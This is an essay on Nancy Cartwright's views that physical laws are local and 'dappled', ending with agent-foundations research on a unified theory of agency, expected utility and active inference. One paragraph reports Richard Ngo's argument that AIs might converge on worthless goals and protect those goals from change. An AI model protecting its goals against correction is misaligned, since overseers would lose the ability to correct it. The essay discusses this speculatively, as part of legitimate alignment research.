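# Nancy Cartwright's "dappled world" and doubts about a unified theory of agency

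## Why Cartwright says the laws of physics do not state the facts

A unified theory of agency would be one mathematical framework for how any agent, whether a person, an animal, a company or a computer program, forms beliefs and acts on the world. Researchers in agent foundations are looking for one, mostly in the hope of making advanced AI safe. They often start from expected utility maximisation, the rule of choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Some writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of this research, doubt that one theory will cover every agent. They cite the philosopher of physics Nancy Cartwright, who doubts that even physics has such universal laws.

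Nancy Cartwright argues in her first book, the essay collection *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), that the fundamental laws of physics are false if read as descriptions of what happens. These laws are the general equations, such as the law of gravitation, that physicists use to explain many different phenomena. Historians of the subject place Cartwright in the "Stanford school", a group of philosophers who study what scientists do at work more than the theories they publish.

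### The covering-law view

Cartwright is arguing against the covering-law account of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim put into its standard form in 1948. On this account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the conditions: the explaining statements must be true, the event must follow from them logically, and at least one of them must be a law that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can explain Mars's position next year by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and the planet's present position and velocity. Requiring a law rules out explanations based on coincidence. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, that does not explain why any one of them is.

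Most critics complained that this account lets in too much, since a falling barometer would seem to explain a storm. Cartwright, in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, the second essay of the book, complains that it lets in too little, because science has few true laws with which to cover anything. Put together from that essay and the one after it, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A law can explain an event only if the law is true.
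2. A law is true only if it describes what the things in its domain actually do. (She calls this the "facticity" view of laws.)
3. Read as descriptions, the fundamental laws are false wherever several causes act at once, which is almost everywhere.
4. Add the qualification "if nothing else interferes" and they become true, but then they apply only where one cause acts alone.
5. Physicists do explain the mixed cases, and they use the unqualified laws to do it.

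If the last three claims are right, the first two cannot both stand. She gives up the idea that explanatory laws state facts.

### Two forces between two bodies

Cartwright's central example comes from *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, the book's third essay. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. For two 1 kg balls 1 m apart, with nothing else nearby, the law gives an attraction of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Suppose each ball also carries an electric charge of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs, of the same sign. Coulomb's law, which has the same form with charges in place of masses, gives a repulsion of 2.25 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. The net force drawing the balls together is then about 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons.

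Neither law gives the total force. The law of gravitation overstates it by half, and Coulomb's law implies that the balls move apart when in fact they approach. The laws are not nearly true either. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the proton and the electron is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational attraction, so the law of gravitation does not come close to describing the total force there. Cartwright contrasts this with a zoology textbook's account of the American knife fish, which swims slowly by rippling a long fin and hides by day. Philosophers have ranked biology below physics because such statements have exceptions. But the statements are true for the most part, and Cartwright denies that the law of gravitation is even that.

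The obvious repair is to restate the law to say that two bodies attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r² if no forces other than gravity are at work. That makes it a ceteris paribus law, one that holds only when nothing else interferes. The Latin means "other things being equal", though Cartwright thinks "other things being right" would be closer. She accepts the restated law as true, but it no longer applies to the charged balls, and explaining complicated cases like theirs was one of the main reasons for wanting the law.

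Her second case is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which a ray of light strikes a surface to the angle at which it continues on the other side. An optics textbook she used states the law without qualification on page 21. Some 500 pages later, it adds that the law holds only in isotropic materials, those with the same optical properties in every direction, and that in other materials the light generally splits into two rays. Adding "usually" to the page 21 version would not make it true, because by her account most materials are not isotropic. Yet people who work with light still use it to understand nearly isotropic materials, even though no law they have at that point justifies doing so.

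The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a harsher complaint that other philosophers make against such laws. A generalisation from economics or biology looks false without the ceteris paribus clause, but adding the clause seems to make it untestable, since any failure can be excused by saying that "something interfered". Cartwright worries instead that her restated law of gravitation, though perfectly clear in meaning, covers very little.

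A defender of the covering-law view can reply that the simple law stands in for a complete one that nobody has found yet. Cartwright answers with an example from her garden. She planted camellias in composted manure that was rich, which camellias like, but still warm, which their roots cannot stand. Many died, and she knew that the heat had killed them. Yet she had no law that camellias die in hot, rich soil, and some of hers may well have thrived because the soil was rich. Suppose the complete law is statistical, and 62 per cent of camellias in exactly those conditions die. Someone who knew that figure would still not know that heat accounts for the deaths and rich soil for the survivors. Appealing to an unknown law, she says, only assures us that an explanation exists somewhere.

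She also doubts that there is always a law to find: "God may have written just a few laws and grown tired." The camellia example shows that people can explain things before they know a covering law, but such a law may still exist, and she doesn't claim the example proves otherwise. In this essay she claims only that an untidy universe is as plausible as a tidy one.

### Are the component forces real?

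Someone who has taken a physics course will probably object that both forces, the 6.67 and the 2.25, are present exactly as their laws state, and that they add up to the force that moves the balls.

Cartwright replies that people add numbers, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." On her view, only the net force acts between the balls. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, held that a body driven north by one force and east by another really does travel as far in each direction as the force in that direction would have carried it alone. Cartwright finds this hard to believe, because a body that heads northeast the whole way never travels due north. And a body pulled equally to the left and to the right stays put, though on Mill's account something has caused it to move several feet each way.

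This is the weakest part of the essay. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, shares Cartwright's disbelief in component forces but still thinks the argument has many gaps. Mill's example concerns motions, which are effects of forces, and effects may lack parts even when their causes have them. Refuting Mill would also rule out only one way to understand the addition. And Cartwright assumes that the net force is the real one. Lewis Creary had argued the opposite in 1981, that the components are real and the net force is only a result of arithmetic. He separated laws of influence, which give the forces that are present, from laws of action, which give what those forces do together. On his reading, the law of gravitation is strictly true of the charged balls because it is meant to give only the gravitational influence, not the total force.

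Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, also argues that a force law gives only the force that one body exerts on another. Newton had separate laws for what happens next. In Newton's argument for adding forces, a northward push determines how far north a body will be after one second, regardless of any eastward push, and an eastward push determines how far east it will be. Together they determine its position, so each force contributes fully to the outcome but neither settles it alone. Spurrett therefore agrees with Cartwright that laws seldom describe outcomes, but denies that this makes them false. Rowbottom also defends the existence of component forces, on historical and operational grounds.

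By 1983 Cartwright had conceded that Creary "may well be right" about forces. Wilson thinks she should not have, and offers a better argument. If the two components and the net force all exist, three forces act on the charged balls. The components together are enough to cause the acceleration, but so is the net force alone, so the motion has more causes than it needs. Wilson would therefore reject the components. But she also holds that one can reject them and still think laws state facts, so rejecting them would not establish Cartwright's conclusion. The two-force case fails to prove that the law of gravitation is false, because Spurrett's reading is natural and nothing in the essay rules it out.

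### Causes with no known rule of combination

Cartwright's reply to Creary still holds for causes other than forces. Mechanics has a general rule for combining causes, and she thinks it may be the only science that always does. Without such a rule, true laws of influence are not enough to work out what happens.

Cartwright's main example is the physics of flows. Fick's law of 1855 makes the flow of a substance through a mixture proportional to how steeply its concentration changes from place to place: J = −D ∂c/∂x. Fourier's law does the same for heat and Ohm's law for electric current. Each law works when only one kind of cause is operating. If a liquid's temperature varies as well as its concentration, the temperature difference also moves the substance (the Soret effect), and Fick's law alone gives the wrong answer. Engineers add a term to account for this, but that term covers only this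 pair of causes and doesn't show how to combine others.

Lars Onsager began the one systematic attempt at a recipe in 1931. Cartwright dismisses it on the authority of C. A. Truesdell, who thought its principles were empty and its successes came from choosing the right variables case by case. But Truesdell was hostile to the work, and Onsager received the 1968 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, so the absence of a general rule here is more disputable than she suggests. She also quotes an engineer's estimate that 90 per cent of engineering systems were beyond the available methods of statistical mechanics, but this is one man's guess about what people could calculate, not about which laws hold.

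Cartwright's sharper example is the carbon atom. Physicists work out the energy levels of its ground state in stages. They first treat each electron as moving in an averaged field, which yields a single level. Correcting for the actual electric repulsion between electrons turns that level into three. They then allow for the interaction between each electron's spin and its orbit, which splits the lowest of the three again, for five in all. The electric repulsion does not cause three levels in the actual atom, because the lowest of those three is neither among the five that occur nor part of any of them. It is true only that there would have been three levels if the electric potential had been the only one. Physicists use this conditional to explain the five levels, but the covering-law view does not explain how a truth about circumstances that don't occur could help explain what does.

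A physicist will point out that quantum mechanics has a rule for carbon, since the five levels follow from the sum of the energy terms. Cartwright accepts that such "super laws" sometimes exist; for the charged balls, one could write a single law containing both terms. She responds that a super law often explains little ("they all do" doesn't explain why a quail bobs its head when it walks), and that even a good one omits how the separate causes produced the result. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but in making it she concedes that a general law covers the facts in these cases.

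Creary's scheme could in principle extend to any mixture of causes. When two causes jointly produce something that neither would produce alone, one posits a hidden influence from each and a law that combines them. Cartwright calls these influences shadow occurrences, and refuses to believe in them without experiments that trace what they do.

Cartwright thinks the shortage of laws is worst where one branch of science meets another. Salt in the water makes potatoes cook faster and altitude makes them cook slower, and neither rule covers salted water on a mountain, though that gap is easy to fill. Her larger example, that physics had no satisfactory way to unite quantum theory with relativity, is too broad. Quantum field theory had already united quantum theory with special relativity, and the problem remains only for general relativity.

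### Models, and belief in electrons

Fick's law, with whatever corrections a given mixture needs, is what physicists call a phenomenological law, which describes how a particular kind of system is observed to behave. Cartwright holds that the true descriptions are local ones like this, fitted to particular cases, and that nature is best described by a great many of them. This reverses the usual view that phenomenological laws are rough consequences of deeper and truer fundamental laws.

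Cartwright still has to explain what the fundamental equations are for. Her answer is the "simulacrum" account of explanation, a simulacrum being a likeness that lacks the substance of the original. On this account, to explain something is to construct a model from which one can derive the phenomenological laws that are true of the case. The model may draw on a theory but need not be consistent with it. The fundamental laws are true of the objects in the model. The first stage of the carbon calculation fits this account well. The model's imaginary electrons move in an averaged field, which no real electron does, and the equation is exactly true of them. The single energy level it yields is accurate enough for some purposes, and when it isn't, physicists change the model.

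In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she contrasted this with the picture she thinks most people have, in which the abstract laws already describe everything and an engineer building a laser only has to find the right abstract description of the materials. She said she had followed laser engineers in their classes, their articles and their Silicon Valley laboratories, and they did not use the principles that way. Cartwright also rejects the realist argument that a model's success would be a strange accident unless its equations were at least close to true of the real thing. In the 1983 book she holds that success at organising and predicting is never an argument for truth, since physicists can treat one system with several equations that cannot all be true and pick whichever suits the problem.

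Cartwright still believes in electrons. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of scientific realism at the time, doubted whether science gives good grounds for believing in things nobody can observe. Cartwright thinks causal explanations give such grounds, because they can be true only if the causes they cite exist. If heat killed the camellias, there was heat, and if electrons hitting a screen caused the flash, there are electrons. Accepting an equation that organises a range of flashes does not commit anyone to the existence of a cause in this way. One may wonder what the word "electron" refers to if the laws about charge and mass are in doubt. To answer, she would have to rely on the many particular things experimenters know how to make electrons do.

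Readers took the book as an attack on realism, and in the third essay Cartwright does accept the label "anti-realist", though she warns that it may mislead. Years later, in The Philosophers' Magazine, she said she did not think she had ever described the book that way. She had attacked the truth of certain very abstract principles.

In the third essay, Cartwright also raises and sets aside the idea that the law of gravitation might be true as a statement about powers. On this reading, two 1 kg masses a metre apart have the power to attract each other with a force of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, whether or not that much force results. Creary called the idea a non-starter, because a power that is not successfully exercised does nothing to explain how fast the bodies move. Cartwright herself wrote that no account of causal powers she knew made a very good start. By the end of the decade, she was defending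 her own account of these powers, which she called capacities.

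## The dappled world: local laws and the arrangements that produce them

By the time of *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright was willing to call many laws of physics true. In the opening chapter, *Fundamentalism versus the patchwork of laws*, she argues against fundamentalism, her name for the view that the basic laws of physics hold everywhere and cover everything that happens. She thinks laws about how things actually behave hold only under the right conditions, which are rare outside laboratories, well-built devices and a few places where they occur naturally, such as the solar system. The physicist Philip Anderson reviewed the book harshly. In her *Comments* on the review, Cartwright replied that the book defends scientific realism and accepts general laws of physics "with which all must be compatible".

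### Capacities

Cartwright can call the laws true because she now reads them as statements about capacities. A capacity is what a thing can contribute by its nature, whether or not the effect appears in a given case. She sets out this reading in the book's third chapter, *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*. The law of gravitation, read this way, gives how strongly one mass attracts another but not how either one moves, so it is true of the two charged balls in her earlier example. This is close to the powers reading she set aside in 1983, and to Creary's view. In her *Reply* to critics at a 2002 symposium on the book, she even says there is good inductive evidence that forces add as vectors.

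Philosophers usually tie a disposition to one kind of result, as they tie fragility to breaking, but a capacity can have many kinds. Cartwright borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's comparison of a baker, who bakes, with a grocer, who doesn't "groce" but sells sugar, weighs tea or wraps up butter. In her physics example, which Towfic Shomar constructed, two electrons start at rest in a tube that is open at one end. They repel each other, and one stays locked inside while the other shoots out into a magnetic field, which bends its path into an insulated chamber attached to the tube. With the right dimensions, this ordinary repulsion leaves the second electron at rest closer to the first than it began. She concludes that we can learn nothing from Coulomb's law alone about how two charges will move.

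A critic may say that all the evidence for capacities comes from behaviour, so one could drop the capacities and state the behaviour directly. Cartwright answers that masses which attract each other share the attracting but no particular motion, since they may approach, stay still or even separate. "Attract" is like "brake", which can mean applying the brakes whether or not the car slows down. This is a good reason for laws to describe more than positions and speeds. But a law about capacities could still hold everywhere, and Cartwright remarks in the *Reply* that the links between properties and capacities she has studied most closely in physics all seem to be universal.

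### Taking a machine apart

Capacities alone do not produce regular motion. That requires what Cartwright calls a nomological machine (from the Greek *nomos*, "law"), a fixed arrangement of parts with stable capacities that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a suitable and stable environment. She adds "(enough)" after "fixed" and "stable", so the standard is practical. Scientific laws, in the sense of regularities, describe what such machines do.

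Kepler's first law is that a planet such as Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The parts of the machine behind this law are the Sun and the planet, treated as point masses, and the capacity is gravitational attraction. Newton proved that an ellipse of this kind requires an inverse-square attraction, so a different capacity would have produced a different path. The path also depends on the arrangement. A planet moving too fast for its distance from the Sun would follow a hyperbola and never return, though the same law of gravitation would give the force on it.

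The last condition is shielding, which means keeping out influences that would disturb the regular behaviour. Mars is shielded naturally, because the other planets are too light and too far away to disturb it much.

Uranus was less well shielded, and its orbit departed from the predictions. Astronomers discovered Neptune by supposing that an unseen body was pulling on Uranus. The physicist Richard Feynman used the case to show how a correct law can lead to new discoveries. Cartwright thinks it shows only that astronomers had misdescribed the circumstances and that they revised the shielding conditions because of Neptune. They had misdescribed the circumstances, but they knew what to look for because they expected the law of gravitation to hold for a planet nobody had seen. In a footnote, she grants that this assumption is the usual justification and suggests that a weaker assumption would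 have been enough.

In *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, Pemberton and Cartwright (2014) describe two ways to deal with a known disturbance. One can add the other planets, and perhaps some comets, to the machine, which improves the predictions but makes the model more complicated and applicable to fewer cases. Or one can keep the simple machine and use the ceteris paribus clause to rule the disturbances out.

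Their account also gives the clause some content, which partly answers the complaint that "if nothing interferes" can be used to excuse any failure. For most such laws, they argue, the clause must at least require that a suitable machine is working properly. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps, and blamed foul air. Once people identified the machine, an infected mosquito biting a person, they could see that the link between swamps and malaria would fail where people slept under nets, and that spraying a swamp would help only if it disrupted the machine, for instance by killing mosquitoes.

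Cartwright predicts that a nomological machine will lie behind any reliable regularity we understand. It is hard to see what would refute this, since she counts even a lever as one, with shielding too obvious to notice.

Peter Lipton raised a more serious difficulty at the symposium. In *The Reach of the Law*, he points out that shielding is always a matter of degree, because no laboratory gets rid of all gravity, dust and noise. If a mixture of causes were enough to put a situation beyond the reach of law, no situation would have laws, and the world would be chaotic everywhere instead of dappled. Cartwright agrees that perfect shielding is rare. But she says that where there are rules for combining capacities, small disturbances leave the predictions approximately right, and that people often know how much shielding is enough without a law that specifies it. Her reply allows for laws in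 the laboratory, but it blurs the boundary between situations that laws cover and situations they don't. If behaviour drifts away from a law gradually as disturbances grow, one natural explanation is that the law still holds and more causes are acting.

### The banknote

Cartwright takes her best-known example from Otto Neurath, a founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists. A thousand-mark note falls in St Stephen's Square in Vienna on a windy day. It flutters about and lands far away, and no available model in mechanics predicts where. By contrast, Newton's second law, F = ma, would describe the fall of a compact ball in a vacuum, where gravity is the only force.

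A fundamentalist will say that the wind also exerts a force on the banknote. One could film the fall, calculate the total force from the note's mass and acceleration, subtract gravity, and call the remainder the force of the wind. Cartwright objects that physics is credible because it assigns forces by strict rules, such as the law of gravitation for two masses. Discussing a similar case in *God's order, man's order and the order of Nature*, Cartwright (2013) says that assigning a force merely to account for the motion reduces physics to the status of psychoanalysis, where an analyst can infer an unconscious desire from the odd behaviour that the desire is meant to explain.

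The example is weaker than it looks, because a fundamentalist would also expect predictions of where the note lands to fail. Physicists have a general account of how moving air pushes on objects, through pressure and friction at their surfaces, and they derive the equations of airflow by applying F = ma to small volumes of air. But they can't solve those equations for a crumpled note in a real square, and even if they could, a tiny difference in one gust might send the note somewhere else. Cartwright can still correctly reply that nobody has checked that the equations cover everything that moves the note.

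### Pyramid and patchwork

Cartwright's *Introduction* to *The Dappled World* opens with the view that the laws "are a patchwork, not a pyramid". She means that different laws hold in different domains, whereas in the traditional pyramid all the laws of the sciences ultimately derive from one small basic set, much as theorems follow from axioms. Cartwright defends Neurath, who had called the idea of a single system "the one big scientific lie", though she doesn't claim that one consistent theory of everything is impossible.

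The pyramid depends on two kinds of reduction, and either could fail. Downward reduction would derive the laws of one science, such as biology, from the physics of molecules. Crosswise reduction would show that laws that hold for physical things inside a laboratory also hold for those outside it. Many philosophers doubt downward reduction. Cartwright's more unusual doubt is about crosswise reduction. The banknote is a crosswise case because it and the ball in the vacuum are both ordinary objects with mass.

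She also draws on how physicists get their best results. The BCS theory of 1957 explains why certain very cold materials carry current without resistance and expel magnetic fields. It describes electrons in a lattice and uses both quantum and classical mechanics. To predict what a superconducting device will do, physicists must also describe the real material and the vessel that cools it, using terms from engineering and several branches of physics. This is good evidence that scientists need a patchwork of theories, but it is harder to tell whether nature itself is a patchwork.

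### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over the dappled world turns on three claims:

- Scientists lack models for most situations. This is about knowledge.
- Nobody should expect one method to serve everywhere. This is about method.
- No universal laws cover everything that happens. This is about the world.

Nobody in this debate disputes the claim about knowledge. The evidence is that scientists have tried to model many real situations and failed.

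The evidence about which methods to use comes from what has worked and from how promising particular proposals look in detail. Cartwright worries that string theory, genetic explanations, evolutionary psychology and game theory get more than their share of attention and money because they promise to be universal. She suggests that this may be why breast-cancer research not based on genes had trouble getting funded. Lipton sums up her advice as "construction and autonomy", meaning that we should build shielded arrangements where control matters and elsewhere use methods that don't depend on physics. But a fundamentalist can take this advice too, because laws that nobody can apply to a problem don't help solve it. And someone who believes in a dappled world may still want to see how far physics can be extended. Cartwright accepts both points, and the claim about method doesn't depend on any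 claim about universal laws.

The claim that the world is dappled has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that exceptionless regularities among surface properties are rare. Seeing a blue light follow a green one on a sealed box doesn't show that it always will, because the box's inner workings may vary. Lipton finds this plausible but unexciting, since deeper laws might govern the workings. In a stronger version, different laws hold in different regions, but Lipton asks why a complete physics wouldn't include them all. Cartwright defends the strongest version, "anomalous dappling", in which some events fall under no law. In her *Introduction* to the symposium, she writes that in some situations "what happens happens by hap", meaning by chance.

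Lipton argues that failed modelling doesn't show that the world is dappled. The failures could mean that some regions have no laws, but they are equally compatible with a complete set of laws that people may never discover. His test is that good evidence for a conclusion would have been different if the conclusion were false. A friend's report of a headache is good evidence because the friend wouldn't have reported one otherwise. Suppose the world is dappled. Lipton has no idea whether scientists would have had more success at modelling if laws covered all of it, because the lawless regions might have been too complicated to model even with laws. He also applies the test to the successes of physics and finds that they are no better as evidence for universal laws.

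Cartwright agreed with nearly all of this. She wrote that the evidence "is not compelling either way", and that she sometimes overstates her case because the vision of a dappled world delights her. She still thinks a dappled world is the wiser bet, and compares the issue to the problem of evil in Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. Someone already sure that a good God exists can explain away the suffering in the world, but nobody would infer such a God from the suffering. Similarly, someone already sure of universal laws can explain why science is patchy, but patchy science is no reason to believe in them. The analogy counts against confident fundamentalism, but it gives no positive reason to think that the banknote's path is lawless. We therefore can't conclude that laws are missing because models are.

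### Hoefer's defence of universal laws

In *For Fundamentalism*, Carl Hoefer thinks physics does provide positive evidence for fundamentalism. He starts with the hydrogen atom, for which physicists can exactly solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The solutions give the electron's allowed energies as −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. A drop from n = 3 to n = 2 therefore releases about 1.9 electronvolts, which matches the red light that hydrogen is observed to emit. The equation also explains why the atom is stable, whereas the capacity of opposite charges to attract suggests that the electron should fall into the proton. One could add a capacity to form stable atoms, but describing it informatively would require the same equation. Atoms such as carbon need the piecemeal approximations that Cartwright described in 1983, but Hoefer attributes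 this to human limitations and thinks the same law is at work in those atoms.

Physicists get the hydrogen results by solving an equation, but they first have to put in the electric attraction between proton and electron, which they take from Coulomb's law. So Hoefer isn't quite right that the results come from solving the equation "and from nothing else". Cartwright can claim the attraction as a capacity, though Hoefer is right that this capacity alone wouldn't produce the energy levels.

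His other case is free fall. Apart from the effects of air resistance, unsupported things all fall at the same rate. Nothing can shield a process from gravity, and physicists who compare Newton's theory with Einstein's are asking which universal law is correct, not whether there is one. Causal stories about gravity have also changed more than the mathematics has. Newton's theory can be written with forces between bodies or with curved space and no forces. According to Hoefer, Cartwright readily grants that fundamentalism looks most plausible for gravity but remains sceptical even there.

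Hoefer generalises from these cases. The same few kinds of particle make up nearly everything around us, and a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer is much the same as one floating in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both. Cartwright's rule against this step is that if all of a theory's successes lie within a clear boundary, and there is good reason to think the boundary matters, one should not extend the theory beyond it. She holds that a theory's "interpretive models", the stock descriptions through which physicists apply it, set this boundary. In quantum mechanics these models supply the Hamiltonian, the term in Schrödinger's equation that represents a system's energy, and physicists know how to write one for only a limited range of situations.

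Hoefer objects that this comes close to saying that laws hold only where someone has shown that they do. To satisfy Cartwright about the petrol exploding in a car engine, a physicist would have to write a Hamiltonian for the whole cylinder and calculate the result. She says she wants only crosswise reduction, but in practice she is asking for downward reduction, which few fundamentalists think anyone could deliver. Stéphanie Ruphy had already disputed Cartwright's case against crosswise reduction in *Is the World Really "Dappled"?* (2003).

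In a reply printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright says she extends a theory well beyond the proven cases. On her view, a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features, inside the laboratory or out. She argues that Hoefer's hypothesis is not simple, because the two hydrogen atoms are subject to different influences and the hypothesis assumes that quantum mechanics can represent all of them.

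Hoefer concedes that today's theories are false in detail, and he puts his faith in their future replacements. If physics were already finished, he writes, he would have to admit that Cartwright's view is more accurate.

Cartwright and the defenders of universal laws disagree less than their labels suggest, because a law can apply everywhere without determining everything that happens. Cartwright mostly accepts that gravity acts on everything, and free fall is strong evidence for this. She doubts that gravity and the other laws together determine where a banknote blown about by the wind will land, and free fall is much weaker evidence for that claim.

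### Order without laws

This doubt is central to Cartwright's later work. In *Contingency and the Order of Nature*, she argues that order comes from powers and mechanisms, her newer words for capacities and nomological machines, rather than from universal laws. Some arrangements of powers fix an outcome, and others may not. She still accepts that every mass has the power to attract. But even Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the exact state of the universe and all its laws, might be unable to predict where the banknote will land, because there may not yet be a fact to predict. She is officially agnostic, saying that the evidence doesn't settle whether the future is determined or open, and that her own view assumes less.

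She also argues, developing an idea from the German philosopher of physics Erhard Scheibe, that universal laws would require remarkable luck. If everything interacts, the laws of motion strictly apply only to the universe as a whole, yet physicists learn them by studying nearly isolated parts. For example, they inferred the law of gravitation partly from how the Earth as a whole moves around the Sun, although the Sun pulls on every bit of the Earth separately. The inference works because, under an inverse-square force, a uniform sphere behaves as if all its mass were at its centre. Cartwright says no other form of force has this property, but Newton showed that a force proportional to distance has it too. This error doesn't undermine her wider point, but appealing to powers instead of universal laws doesn't remove the need for luck. Galileo could learn about gravity from balls rolling down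 a smooth slope only because the world happens to contain powers that are stable and have observable effects when other influences are small.

Parts of Cartwright's programme have become mainstream in philosophy of science. Pemberton and Cartwright note that mechanisms are now widely discussed, and in her 2013 paper she lists a dozen or so ways in which philosophers and historians describe science without universal, exceptionless laws. She admits that most of these authors confine their conclusions to the practices they study and don't draw her general one. *Dethroning the Queen* (2022) continues her case against treating physics as the queen of the sciences.

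The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell offers a more modest pluralism. Mendel's law of segregation implies that the two versions of a gene end up in equal numbers of sperm or egg cells. The law has held only since sexual reproduction evolved, and it fails in some organisms because certain genes are passed on more than half the time. Mitchell would ask how stable the law is, and under what changes of conditions, instead of whether it is a real law. By this measure, most fundamental laws of physics are more stable than Mendel's, and biologists can use his without first settling whether any law is universal.

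## What a unified theory of agency would be

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works independently, is looking for a unified theory of agency. He sees so many similarities between the parts of a person's mind, whole people, companies, countries and civilisations that he expects the right theory to cover them all. John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, considers an equally wide range of systems. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discusses agency in *E. coli* bacteria and financial markets.

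Alignment researchers want such a theory because the AIs that worry them most don't exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them. Ngo once laid out an argument that, as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until they converge on maximising something simple and worthless, such as the number of squiggles in the universe. In *Coalitional agency*, he says this might not happen because humans may try to prevent it, and so may the AIs themselves, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal. Experiments on existing models alone can't settle whether AIs' goals will converge in this way, but a theory of how goals change as agents become more capable might.

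Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that engineering works well mainly where the basic theory is already solid, because trial and error is hopeless until theory narrows the search. He plans to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good alignment target among them, and direct the AI's problem-solving toward it. Modern language models are a difficult case for his argument, since engineers built them largely by trial and error, with little theory of why they work. His argument is stronger for predicting what a system will do in untested situations than for building a capable one.

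### Expected utility maximisation

The standard candidate for a general theory is expected utility maximisation. Suppose an agent gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. It can take the middle outcome for sure, or toss a fair coin to get either the best or the worst. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent takes the middle outcome. It would prefer the gamble only if the chance of the best outcome rose above 60 per cent.

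The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual way to measure the 0.6, which is to find the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. The number is not an amount of pleasure or money. Only the relative distances between the utilities matter, so with utilities of 5, 3.4 and 1, the coin toss is worth 3 and the agent still takes the middle outcome.

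In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences fit this pattern. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
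- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences meet all four if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value the agent can be represented as maximising.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved less than people often assume. For one thing, real preferences may not meet their conditions. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. But the second choice is the first with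 $2,400 taken away from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so the independence condition requires people to choose the same way both times, and no utility function over amounts of money fits the choices of those who switch.

The theorem doesn't show that these people are irrational either, because that depends on whether its conditions are good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

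Fitting the pattern also doesn't show that an agent has a utility function inside it. The encyclopedia's companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, points out that the same agent can also be represented as failing to maximise expected utility, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Choosing between these descriptions takes evidence besides the preferences. The theorem also puts no limit on what an agent wants, so an agent devoted to squiggles can satisfy it as well as a morally good one.

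Ngo thinks expected utility theory works well for one-off choices between fixed options, but badly for agents that learn new concepts. The theory separates beliefs from goals, whereas real agents express both in the same concepts. A conservationist who sets out to save a species, and then learns that it is really two species, has to revise her beliefs and her goals at the same time. Agents also rely on habits they learned by trial and error, often long before they know why the habits work. Ngo finds deep learning and reinforcement learning too broad for anyone to have said much about them in general, so he doesn't think a theory of either fills these gaps.

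### Active inference and coalitions

Active inference comes from neuroscience and starts with prediction. On this theory, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts the signals from the senses. When a prediction fails, the error passes upwards. Predictions also shape what people perceive. Someone looking at a picture of scattered blotches may see only blotches until a friend mentions a dog, and from then on can't help seeing the dog.

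The theory treats action in the same way. When a prediction conflicts with what an agent senses, the agent can revise its belief or act to change the world. If the belief is rigid enough, changing the world is easier, and the belief functions as a goal. A thirsty person in some sense predicts that the glass will be at her lips, and her arm moves to make the prediction true.

Expected utility is a special case. One can write a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the logarithm of each probability as a utility. The agent with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 then "expects" those outcomes with probabilities of about 49, 33 and 18 per cent. The logarithms of these probabilities are the old utilities minus a constant, so the agent makes the same choices, provided it places no value on gaining information.

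Ngo admires active inference but thinks it leaves out conflict. Game theorists can describe how two utility maximisers bargain or bluff, but as far as he knows, nobody can yet describe how two goals do so inside one active inference agent. In the theory, an agent's parts cooperate and competition happens only between agents, which makes the level of the individual agent special. Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that holds for an agent's parts and the groups it belongs to as well as for the agent itself.

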